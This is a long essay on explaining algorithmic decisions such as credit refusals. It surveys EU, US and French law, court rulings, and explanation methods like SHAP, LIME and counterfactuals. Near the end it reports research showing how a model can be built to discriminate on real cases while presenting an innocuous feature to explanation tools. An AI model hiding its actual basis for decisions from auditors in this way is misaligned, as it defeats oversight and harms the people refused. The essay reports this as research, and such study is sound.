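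The third system is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk to children whom callers report to a Pennsylvania county. It draws on records from jails, courts, and homelessness and behavioural health services. Staff use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county has been unusually open about the tool. It published much of its data and its methods, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher watch the screening centre at work.

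Experts still disagree about whether the tool is biased. Its designers reported in a paper that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found racial disparities in its predictions, but also found that staff reduced these disparities by mistrusting the predictions. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk thinks county officials should have defended their goals and trade-offs in a forum that the affected families could reach.

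They probably should have, but that wouldn't settle the dispute. If an official says the tool is worth having because it treats Black and white families more equally, the audience needs to know whether it does, and must ask the same experts. There also wouldn't have been much of a dispute if the county had kept its data secret. Pamuk accepts that transparency helps when institutions can check the experts, and this case suggests that a system-level justification needs transparency.

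### Do private firms owe the same?

In Pamuk's account, citizens can demand a justification because the government acts in their name, which a bank does not do. Lazar distinguishes authorities that act in our name from companies that act on our behalf and companies that act merely by our leave. When governments make platforms enforce copyright, the platforms govern on our behalf, and Lazar thinks they owe nearly as much as a public agency would. These platforms tend to remove too much material because they are liable for what they miss, and in effect they rewrite copyright law without authority. An ordinary lender acts merely by our leave. It must be able to show that it has permission to operate, but the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it.

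So Lazar's argument offers little to the refused loan applicant. Gabriel offers her more, since he counts credit and hiring among the systems that shape people's life chances and says that using opaque algorithms there is in tension with Rawls's publicity condition. Stone and Mittelstadt take a position between the two. On their view, the law may already entitle a lender to set loan conditions, but a software supplier that starts making substantive choices about who gets credit has acquired a power that nobody gave it.

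Lazar argues that customers' consent is often not enough to justify companies' power over them. Consent needs a reasonable alternative, which people who depend on digital services often lack, and sharing your data allows companies to draw conclusions about other people who never agreed. Stone and Mittelstadt add that consent is least likely to be valid for poor and marginalised people, who have the fewest alternatives, and would rely on it only where the stakes are low. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac proposes giving boards of randomly chosen citizens authority over large platforms' algorithms, so that governments don't acquire the power that companies lose.

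The duty of consideration applies more easily to private firms, because it doesn't depend on acting in anyone's name. A bank that invites applications but can't consider a relevant fact treats the applicant badly, whoever owns the bank. Legislatures can also attach conditions to firms' permission to operate. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) would give people in the UK a right to reasons for adverse credit decisions, whether a person or a machine made them. The right would be modelled on a duty that US creditors already have.

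### Would it be enough to publish the aims and the rules?

If the duty is mainly to let people judge a system, its operators might meet it by publishing how the system was designed and how well it works. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) proposes explaining and justifying inscrutable algorithms by making their design public. According to *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026), such proposals ask for the system's goals, how its developers turned them into specifications, and how well it meets them, including its biases and how well human oversight works. None of this requires explaining the model's inner workings. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that having to reveal how a system decides gives its operator a reason to find out, so publication may also improve the organisation.

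This would satisfy most of what Pamuk wants and much of what Lazar wants. The main gap is that a model may not follow the rule its owner publishes. If a bank's model had learned to give lower scores to people born abroad, as in Zednik's example, good overall accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Outside testers might find it by changing the birthplace and checking whether the score changed, but only if they thought to test birthplace, and they could miss a more unusual combination of factors.

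Buijsman objects that publishing a system's aims and performance lets people challenge the system as a whole but not a particular decision. Even a good system makes mistakes, and someone who thinks a decision about her was badly reasoned needs to know the reasoning. On Lazar's view, the community might have no complaint about a lender with fair rules and a low published error rate. But if one of those errors came from putting a stranger's debts in an applicant's file, the lender has not given her due consideration, and she can't learn of the mistake from the published error rate.

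## What explanations does the law now require?

In the European Union, an applicant who suspects that a company has confused her with somebody else can ask to see the data it used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and to some account of how it used those data to reach an automated decision. For years lawyers disagreed about how detailed that account had to be.

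### The wording of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, Article 22 requires it at least to let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention explanations.

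Articles 13 to 15 come closer to requiring an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people how their data is used even if nobody asks, and Article 15 gives people the right to ask. All three entitle someone who faces automated decision-making to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to information about the significance and likely consequences of that decision-making for them.

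Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision itself among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the introductory passages in which EU legislators give their reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty on its own.

### Did it create a right to explanation?

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two Oxford researchers, wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. They thought an adequate explanation would at least have to show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out, for example, whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to members of a minority.

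Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular automated decision explained. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general, which an organisation can do before it decides anything, from explaining a particular decision, which it can do only afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time an organisation obtains the data, usually before any decision, so they can require only the general explanation. Article 15 uses the same words and presumably requires the same thing. Legislators had also considered putting a right to an explanation of the decision in the binding text, but left it in a non-binding recital. Wachter and colleagues concluded that people had only a more modest "right to be informed".

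Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps her use her other rights. They also doubted that the general account of a model can be so clearly separated from the explanation of a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who fully understands the model and knows its inputs can work out why it refused a given applicant.

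That second argument works well for a short scorecard but doesn't help much with a large neural network, because nobody fully understands one. A bank could also describe its model in general terms ("we consider income, debts and payment history") without revealing anything about a particular refusal. The argument from purpose is stronger, because Article 22 lets people contest decisions, and people who don't know the grounds for a decision mostly have to guess how to contest it.

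Opinion moved towards Selbst and Powles. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, wrote shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act that the debate seemed to have shifted in favour of a right to explanation. It cited an adviser to the EU's highest court, Advocate General Pikamäe, who thought that Article 15 covered both the method of calculating a score and the reasons for a particular result.

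### When a credit score is already a decision

Pikamäe gave that advice in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but would not reveal which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in making, carrying out or ending a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. If the Court had accepted the argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated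 and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making the decision.

The ruling sensibly puts the duty on the company that knows the model. But SCHUFA may not know the minimum score a bank requires, so its explanation can leave out that part of the reason for a refusal. The phrase "draws strongly" is also open to dispute. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence may fall outside Article 22, even if the score changes many of their decisions.

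### A phone contract for €10 a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company has to explain. The case that answered this question concerned an Austrian woman, whom the courts call CK. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

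According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency sent CK a score indicating very good credit and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Either the agency had explained a different calculation from the one the phone operator relied on, or its explanation was wrong.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR. The ruling became final, and the City of Vienna had to enforce it. But the city rejected CK's application, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then sued the city.

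The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula behind the score, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought CK should get a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

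The CJEU held in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in their case. It reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people can't effectively put their point of view or contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The court used Recital 71, which is not binding, to support this reading of the article.

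The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. This is why the organisation does not have to disclose its whole algorithm, but it can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for explaining nothing.

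The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary whose translated title should read "need not disclose", connects the idea with a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. Wachter and Mittelstadt had denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, but they helped develop the method the Court suggested for satisfying one.

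A counterfactual can be true and short, which makes it attractive for a model that nobody can summarise accurately, but it leaves a lot out. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with an address in another district, she would learn that her address mattered, but not what else did or whether the agency had her address right. To check the address, she would need to see her data, which Article 15 separately entitles her to do. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, describes the duty as making clear which data the company used and "how they have been used". A single counterfactual explains little about how the data were used.

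### Who gets to see the trade secret

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see.

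This stops a company from deciding for itself what it may keep secret, and gives somebody a chance to compare the explanation with the real calculation. The Vienna court had worried that companies could otherwise send people false information, a reasonable worry given CK's experience. The CJEU answered that the agency had to explain the profiling it had actually carried out, including why the result differed from the one it sent her. But the Court did not adopt the expert's plan to give her other people's scores so that she could check for herself. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation will usually have no reason to go to court, so the comparison may never happen.

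### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only if a decision is automated or somebody relies heavily on a score. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an affected person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must explain what part the system played in reaching the decision, and what the decision's main elements were.

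The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers uses such as assessing creditworthiness, hiring, education, public benefits, migration and policing, but Article 86 excludes its systems that help to run critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, who must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can make exceptions. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so Article 15 of the GDPR still governs a fully automated refusal.

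Article 86 suits the refused loan applicant better than the GDPR does in one way, because she can ask the bank itself about the main elements of its decision. These would seem to include a minimum score that the bank has just raised. It is less clear whether the bank must explain how the model produced her score, since it could argue that "your score was below our minimum" states the main element. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, a standard the bank's answer would not meet. CDBF thinks courts may look to the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling when they interpret Article 86, which would help the applicant.

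### Has the EU delayed the right?

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, with most of the Act. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. Those sections now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so that article has formally applied since August 2026.

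In effect, though, the Omnibus very probably delays Article 86 too, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could reply that Annex III already identifies those systems. Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was in service before the high-risk rules start, the amended text applies the Act to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A bank that used a credit model in October 2026 could therefore argue that it owed nobody an explanation under Article 86. No provision states this outright, and a court might resist the argument because it would leave in force a right that almost nobody could use.

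The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. According to the recitals of the Omnibus, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, later units of the same model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A lender might start using a scoring system in 2029 and still fall outside the Act because its supplier first sold that model in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such deadline. It is also uncertain whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change in its design. If it does, the exemption will matter much less, because lenders tend to update their models.

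Article 22 of the GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to significant automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The new wording would make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The regulation of July 2026 did not enact this proposal, which is in a separate bill. The change would make it easier to automate decisions, but the duty to explain them comes from Article 15.

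### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to explain refusals long before neural networks raised concerns about explainability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

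The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving an applicant more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help her. The lender must name the factors it actually scored, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful and specific, but not very deep. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" learns a true cause of her refusal, but not how long a history she would have needed.

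The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it made clear that a lender can't withhold specific reasons on the grounds that its model is too complicated or opaque to provide them. In 2023 it warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that reason didn't match the real one. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

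The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that uses a neural network must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator reads those rules, and they may reasonably guess that it will not check compliance closely. A court could still reach the 2022 circular's conclusion from the regulation itself, which contains no exception for complicated models.

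### Colorado's disclosures

Outside credit, Colorado made the most ambitious American attempt at a general duty. It passed an AI Act in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Like Article 86, it applies even if a human makes the final decision.

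An organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The organisation may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so. Unlike EU law, the act does not require the organisation to show those secrets to an authority first.

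None of this clearly requires the organisation to explain why the system gave a person a particular score. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. A rejected tenant in Denver may therefore have her case reconsidered by someone who knows what counted against her, without learning it herself. A refused borrower, by contrast, is already entitled to the principal reasons under federal law. The act also lets a person have incorrect personal data corrected, but it does not require anyone to correct a score.

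The state's attorney general could narrow this gap, since the act requires the office to adopt rules on what the disclosures contain by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to this timing on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce and argued that companies should get at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had kept the January date in its October draft and offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise that Crenshaw said was not binding.

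In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might also delay the start date. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the date as 1 January 2027, and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

Enforcement will be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct an alleged violation before taking action, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

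### France's stricter rule for the state

Many countries outside the EU have followed the GDPR's approach. Swiss law, for example, gives people a right to know "the logic on which the decision is based", and CDBF expects Swiss courts to interpret this right much as the CJEU interprets Article 15. France requires more of its own officials. Under its Digital Republic Act of 2016, a person subject to an individual administrative decision based partly or wholly on an algorithm can ask how much and in what way the algorithm contributed. Officials must also disclose the data they used, the operations the system carried out, its parameters and, where appropriate, the weights it gave them in that person's case.

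Dun & Bradstreet wanted to keep the weights secret. A French claimant could receive something like the weighted sum that Kim and Routledge use to illustrate their proposal, with her own figures filled in. That is easy enough for a benefit formula, but a neural network has no such short list of weights.

France's Constitutional Council addressed that problem in 2018, when it held that officials may not base a decision solely on an algorithm unless they have enough command of it to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled the person's case. It concluded that they therefore may not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. The ruling makes explanation a condition of use, as the House of Lords committee wanted that same year, but it applies only to the state, not to private companies such as banks, and only when no human takes part in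 the decision.

### What one refused applicant would learn

Suppose the same opaque model leads to the same refusal in different places. In Vienna, if nobody reviewed the model's output, the applicant could demand an intelligible account of how the lender or credit agency used her data, perhaps with a counterfactual. This is a local causal explanation. Its legal purpose is to let her contest the refusal, although it may also help her with recourse. If a loan officer made a real decision with the model's help, the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 once it becomes usable, and she would learn the model's role and the main elements of the bank's decision.

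In Denver, federal law would give her up to about four true causes, but wouldn't require anyone to tell her how much each one mattered. The Colorado act would add facts about the process, such as who built the system, and a chance of human review. In Paris, she could get the fullest explanation only if the state had refused her something, such as a housing benefit.

None of these laws requires a lender to show that its criteria are good. A lender that rejects applicants because their cars are old complies with Regulation B by stating that reason. Other laws, especially those against discrimination, restrict which criteria a lender may use, and a faithful explanation can help an applicant discover that a lender has broken those laws.

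Much less is known about whether organisations give the explanations they owe. CK's case is discouraging, since a final court ruling in 2019 got her no further information, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her. But a dispute that reaches the EU's highest court is hardly typical, and other companies may answer requests promptly without anyone hearing about it. Counting complaints would not settle the matter, because people rarely complain about an explanation that sounds right. To measure compliance, a regulator would have to sample explanations that companies had already sent and compare each one with what the model did.

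## Why is it hard to explain what a deep learning model did?

A regulator would have trouble comparing a company's explanation with what its model did if the model were a deep neural network. Buijsman points out that people have access to all the operations such a network performs, but there are too many to survey and any single one is hard to interpret.

Each unit in a network does a simple calculation. It multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal if the total is above a threshold. The units form layers, and a network counts as deep if it has at least two hidden layers between the input and the output. But Fleisher notes that some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. A person reading one weight per second would need more than 3,000 years to read 100 billion.

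### A network small enough to read

Size is only part of the problem, because even a very small network can be hard to explain. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants based on whether they have a good income and whether they have low debt, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50 points.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 80 | Approved |
| Good | High | 40 | Refused |
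| Poor | Low | 30 | Refused |
| Poor | High | 20 | Refused |

Let I be 1 for a good income and 0 for a poor one, and let D be 1 for low debt and 0 for high debt. A network with a single hidden unit can produce these scores:

score = 20 + 20I + 10D + 30 × max(0, I + D − 1)

The last term is the contribution of the hidden unit, which outputs 1 if the applicant has both a good income and low debt, and 0 otherwise. A good income therefore adds 20 points for someone with high debt and 50 points for someone with low debt, so nobody can say how many points it adds without knowing the applicant's debt.

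Reading the weights doesn't help much, because a different network gives exactly the same scores:

score = −10 + 50I + 40D + 30 × max(0, 1 − I − D)

This hidden unit outputs 1 only if the applicant has neither advantage. The direct weight on income is now 50 instead of 20, but both networks give every applicant the same score. An auditor who compared the two networks might conclude that income matters more in the second, because a weight can be interpreted only in combination with all the other weights.

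With 100 features (the pieces of information a model uses), there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that could interact like this, and a deep network can let all of them interact at once. Its later layers also work on the outputs of earlier units instead of on incomes and debts. Fleisher uses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for not knowing which features of the world a network's parts correspond to. Finding the links might still not be enough, because a unit could track some mixture of age, postcode and shopping habits that predicts default but matches no human concept.

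### Dividing up the shortfall

Most explanation methods therefore study how the output depends on the inputs instead of examining the weights. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the responsibility for an output. According to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the best-known tool for this is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. SHAP treats the features as the participants and the model's output as the proceeds.

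The refused applicant with a poor income and high debt scored 20, which is 60 points less than the approved applicant. Those 60 points can be divided between income and debt by starting with the approved applicant's details and swapping in the refused applicant's one at a time. Swapping income first lowers the score by 50 points (from 80 to 30), and then swapping debt lowers it by 10 (from 30 to 20). In the other order, swapping debt lowers the score by 40 points (from 80 to 40), and then swapping income lowers it by 20 (from 40 to 20). Averaging over the two orders attributes 35 of the 60 points to income and 25 to debt.

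With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. Here v(S) is the score after swapping in the features in S, so the second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it comes next. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

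Shapley values are popular partly because they are the only shares that satisfy four attractive rules. The shares add up to the whole difference, a feature that never changes the score gets a share of zero, interchangeable features get equal shares, and the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. But the shares are unique only once someone has chosen v, which includes choosing whom to compare the applicant with.

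Suppose the bank compares her with the applicant who scored 40. Both have high debt, so income accounts for the whole 20-point gap. In the first calculation, debt accounted for more than 40% of the shortfall. Both calculations are correct, but she would get different reasons for the same refusal depending on which one the bank used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this is not a defect, because different starting points answer different questions. On this view, the mistake is to report "the Shapley value" of a feature without saying what v was. That seems mathematically right, but the bank must still decide which question to answer, and an applicant who receives a list of reasons won't know that the bank had a choice. There is also no obvious default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so the choice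 between zero, the mean and the median can change the attribution considerably.

She also can't learn from either calculation how to get the loan. With a good income and the same debt she would score 40, and with low debt and the same income she would score 30. Both scores would get her another refusal, so fixing her income alone isn't enough, even though a split of 35 to 25 suggests that income is her main problem.

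When features are correlated, swapping them one at a time can produce people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a model's scores for such people may be meaningless. The alternative is to fill in the other features with values typical of people like the applicant. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that requires estimates that are infeasible to obtain except in special cases, and when two features are perfectly correlated, the two approaches can give results that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

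The calculation also becomes very long. With 30 features, each Shapley value depends on more than 500 million sets of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every model. SHAP therefore usually estimates the values from samples.

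An older tool, LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a simple model to a small part of the complicated one. It makes many altered copies of an application, with a higher salary in one and a smaller debt in another, and records what the network does with each. It then fits a linear model to the results. Leaving out some detail from the version in Babic and Cohen (2023), *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

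Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Babic and Cohen stress that mathematics can't settle how to measure closeness or complexity, so LIME's users have choices to make too.

Such methods can still be very useful. In Fleisher's example, a classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies reliably, but LIME showed that it was using the snow in the background. A developer doesn't need to know exactly how much the snow mattered to see that this classifier will fail on a husky in snow. The refused applicant needs more precision, because she may spend a year acting on what the bank tells her.

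### The nearest approval

A counterfactual explanation would tell her more directly what to change. In the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, a computer takes her application x and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score she wants, d measures how far x′ is from x, and λ sets how much it matters to reach the score. Increasing λ until the altered application succeeds gives an approval that is close to her actual situation.

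Huang and Grote report that counterfactual explanation has become the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them. It requires few resources and works on any model without examining its internals. It also suits the way people think, since children learn to reason about what might have been sometime between the ages of five and twelve. A counterfactual is also easy to check, because anyone who can run the model can enter the altered application and see whether it succeeds.

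In the loan example, the counterfactual shows that she needs both a good income and low debt to be approved, which the 35–25 split concealed. But this holds only if income and debt are all or nothing. Suppose instead that I and D can take any value from 0 to 1, and that the first formula still gives the score. She would then reach exactly 50 points by raising her income all the way and reducing her debt a quarter of the way, or by reducing her debt all the way and raising her income 40% of the way.

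Which of these is nearest depends on d. If d weights both scales equally, the total changes are 1.25 and 1.4, so the computer recommends the big rise in income. If d counts a change in income double, because raises are hard to get, the totals are 2.25 and 1.8, so it recommends paying off the debt. Huang and Grote note that it is contentious whether anyone can sensibly define similarity here at all. For this applicant, similarity depends on her job and family, which the bank may know very little about.

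### What happened when researchers tested the explanations

For images, attribution methods usually produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Some methods passed, but for others, including guided backpropagation, the map hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the later layers. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. A doctor shown such a map might find it convincing simply because it outlines the organ she is looking at.

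The test can only expose bad methods. A map that changes along with the weights may still highlight the wrong things.

Researchers also found that explanation methods disagree. Fleisher, citing 2022 work by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, explains that LIME and SHAP might pick different features as the most important for the same output. Neither is necessarily wrong, since they may be answering different questions, as the two loan calculations did. But the disagreement lets a company with several methods publish whichever answer it prefers.

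More recently, researchers have found that SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run of SHAP lists the main factors as the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run on the same model and application instead lists her savings, checking account and credit history.

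The loan example shows how this can happen. SHAP usually compares an applicant with a random sample of other people and averages the results. Suppose the sample contains the 80-point applicant and two people who scored 30. Debt then accounts for 15 points of the average shortfall and income for about 12. If the two others had scored 40, debt would account for about 8 points and income for 25. The bank would therefore tell her that the main reason was debt if it used the first sample, and income if it used the second.

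Real samples are larger, which helps, but not always enough. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each applicant, with a new sample of 100 people each time, on a type of neural network designed for tables. On a small German credit dataset, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. On a much larger American credit dataset, it did so in only 70%, and two runs had different top features in 43% of comparisons. A more sophisticated way of choosing the sample reduced the 43% to 32%. Another method was much more consistent, but its results often differed from those SHAP gave using all the training data. Looking only at confident predictions did not help much, because their explanations could also be unstable.

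Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP repeatedly and reporting how much the results vary. This seems practical for a bank. By their figures, one run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant, so five runs would take less than a minute per applicant. It is less clear what the bank should write to Alice, because an honest letter saying that her savings were the main reason in three runs out of five would not be much use to her.

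All of this assumes the company wants to give a faithful explanation. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to build a model that fools LIME and SHAP. Both tools query a model with artificial cases, which tend to look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart. Their model discriminated by race on real cases and used an innocuous feature on artificial ones, so the tools often reported the innocuous feature. In 2023 Gabriel Laberge and colleagues published a way to fool SHAP by biasing the sample it uses for comparison. The bank in the loan example could hide the role of debt in much the same way, without lying, by comparing the refused applicant with people who also had high debt.

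Better software might fix some of these problems, but a mathematical result suggests that one will remain. Some attribution methods produce shares that add up to the whole difference and combine across models as Shapley's do. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for rich enough classes of models, including neural networks, such a method can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about how the model behaves, such as what would happen if an input changed.

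The loan example helps show why. Suppose another bank's model gives everybody 20 points, plus 35 for a good income and 25 for low debt. As before, someone with neither gets 20, someone with both gets 80, and the 60-point shortfall splits into 35 for income and 25 for debt, so the two banks would send identical explanations. But at the second bank, a good income alone would bring the applicant's score to 55 and get her approved, while at the first she would be refused again. She could not tell from the numbers 35 and 25 which bank she was dealing with.

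The theorem is mainly a reason not to read an attribution as advice, and it doesn't make attribution useless. A bank can answer this particular question by running the model on the changed application, as the counterfactual method does.

Some researchers are trying to repair the method by changing v. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reviews known flaws of SHAP scores and proposes corrected ones that use a v based on logic. Roughly, this v depends on whether a set of features is enough to guarantee the decision whatever the others are. For the refused applicant, a poor income guarantees a refusal, and so does high debt. If v is 1 for any set of features that guarantees the refusal and 0 for any other, income and debt each get a score of one half. That seems closer to what she needs to hear, particularly if the bank adds that either one was enough. But proving that some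 features guarantee a decision for every possible value of the others is much harder for a large network than for a table with four rows.

### Can a simplified explanation still give understanding?

Some critics object to how these methods work, not only to their test results. Babic and Cohen call them "insincere-by-design". LIME builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first but works in a completely different way and sometimes gives different answers. If it always gave the same answers, the bank could use it instead of the network. So, they argue, the applicant gets an explanation made up afterwards, which may have little to do with why the network refused her. In an earlier paper, Babic and other colleagues called the result "ersatz understanding".

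Fleisher grants that the second model works differently and is imperfectly faithful, but argues that it can still give people real understanding. Scientists often use models like this. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and quantity. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another, which is false of every gas. Yet a student who learns it understands something about why a sealed container may burst in a fire. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model with an infinite number of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions are false, but they remove distractions so that biologists can see how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

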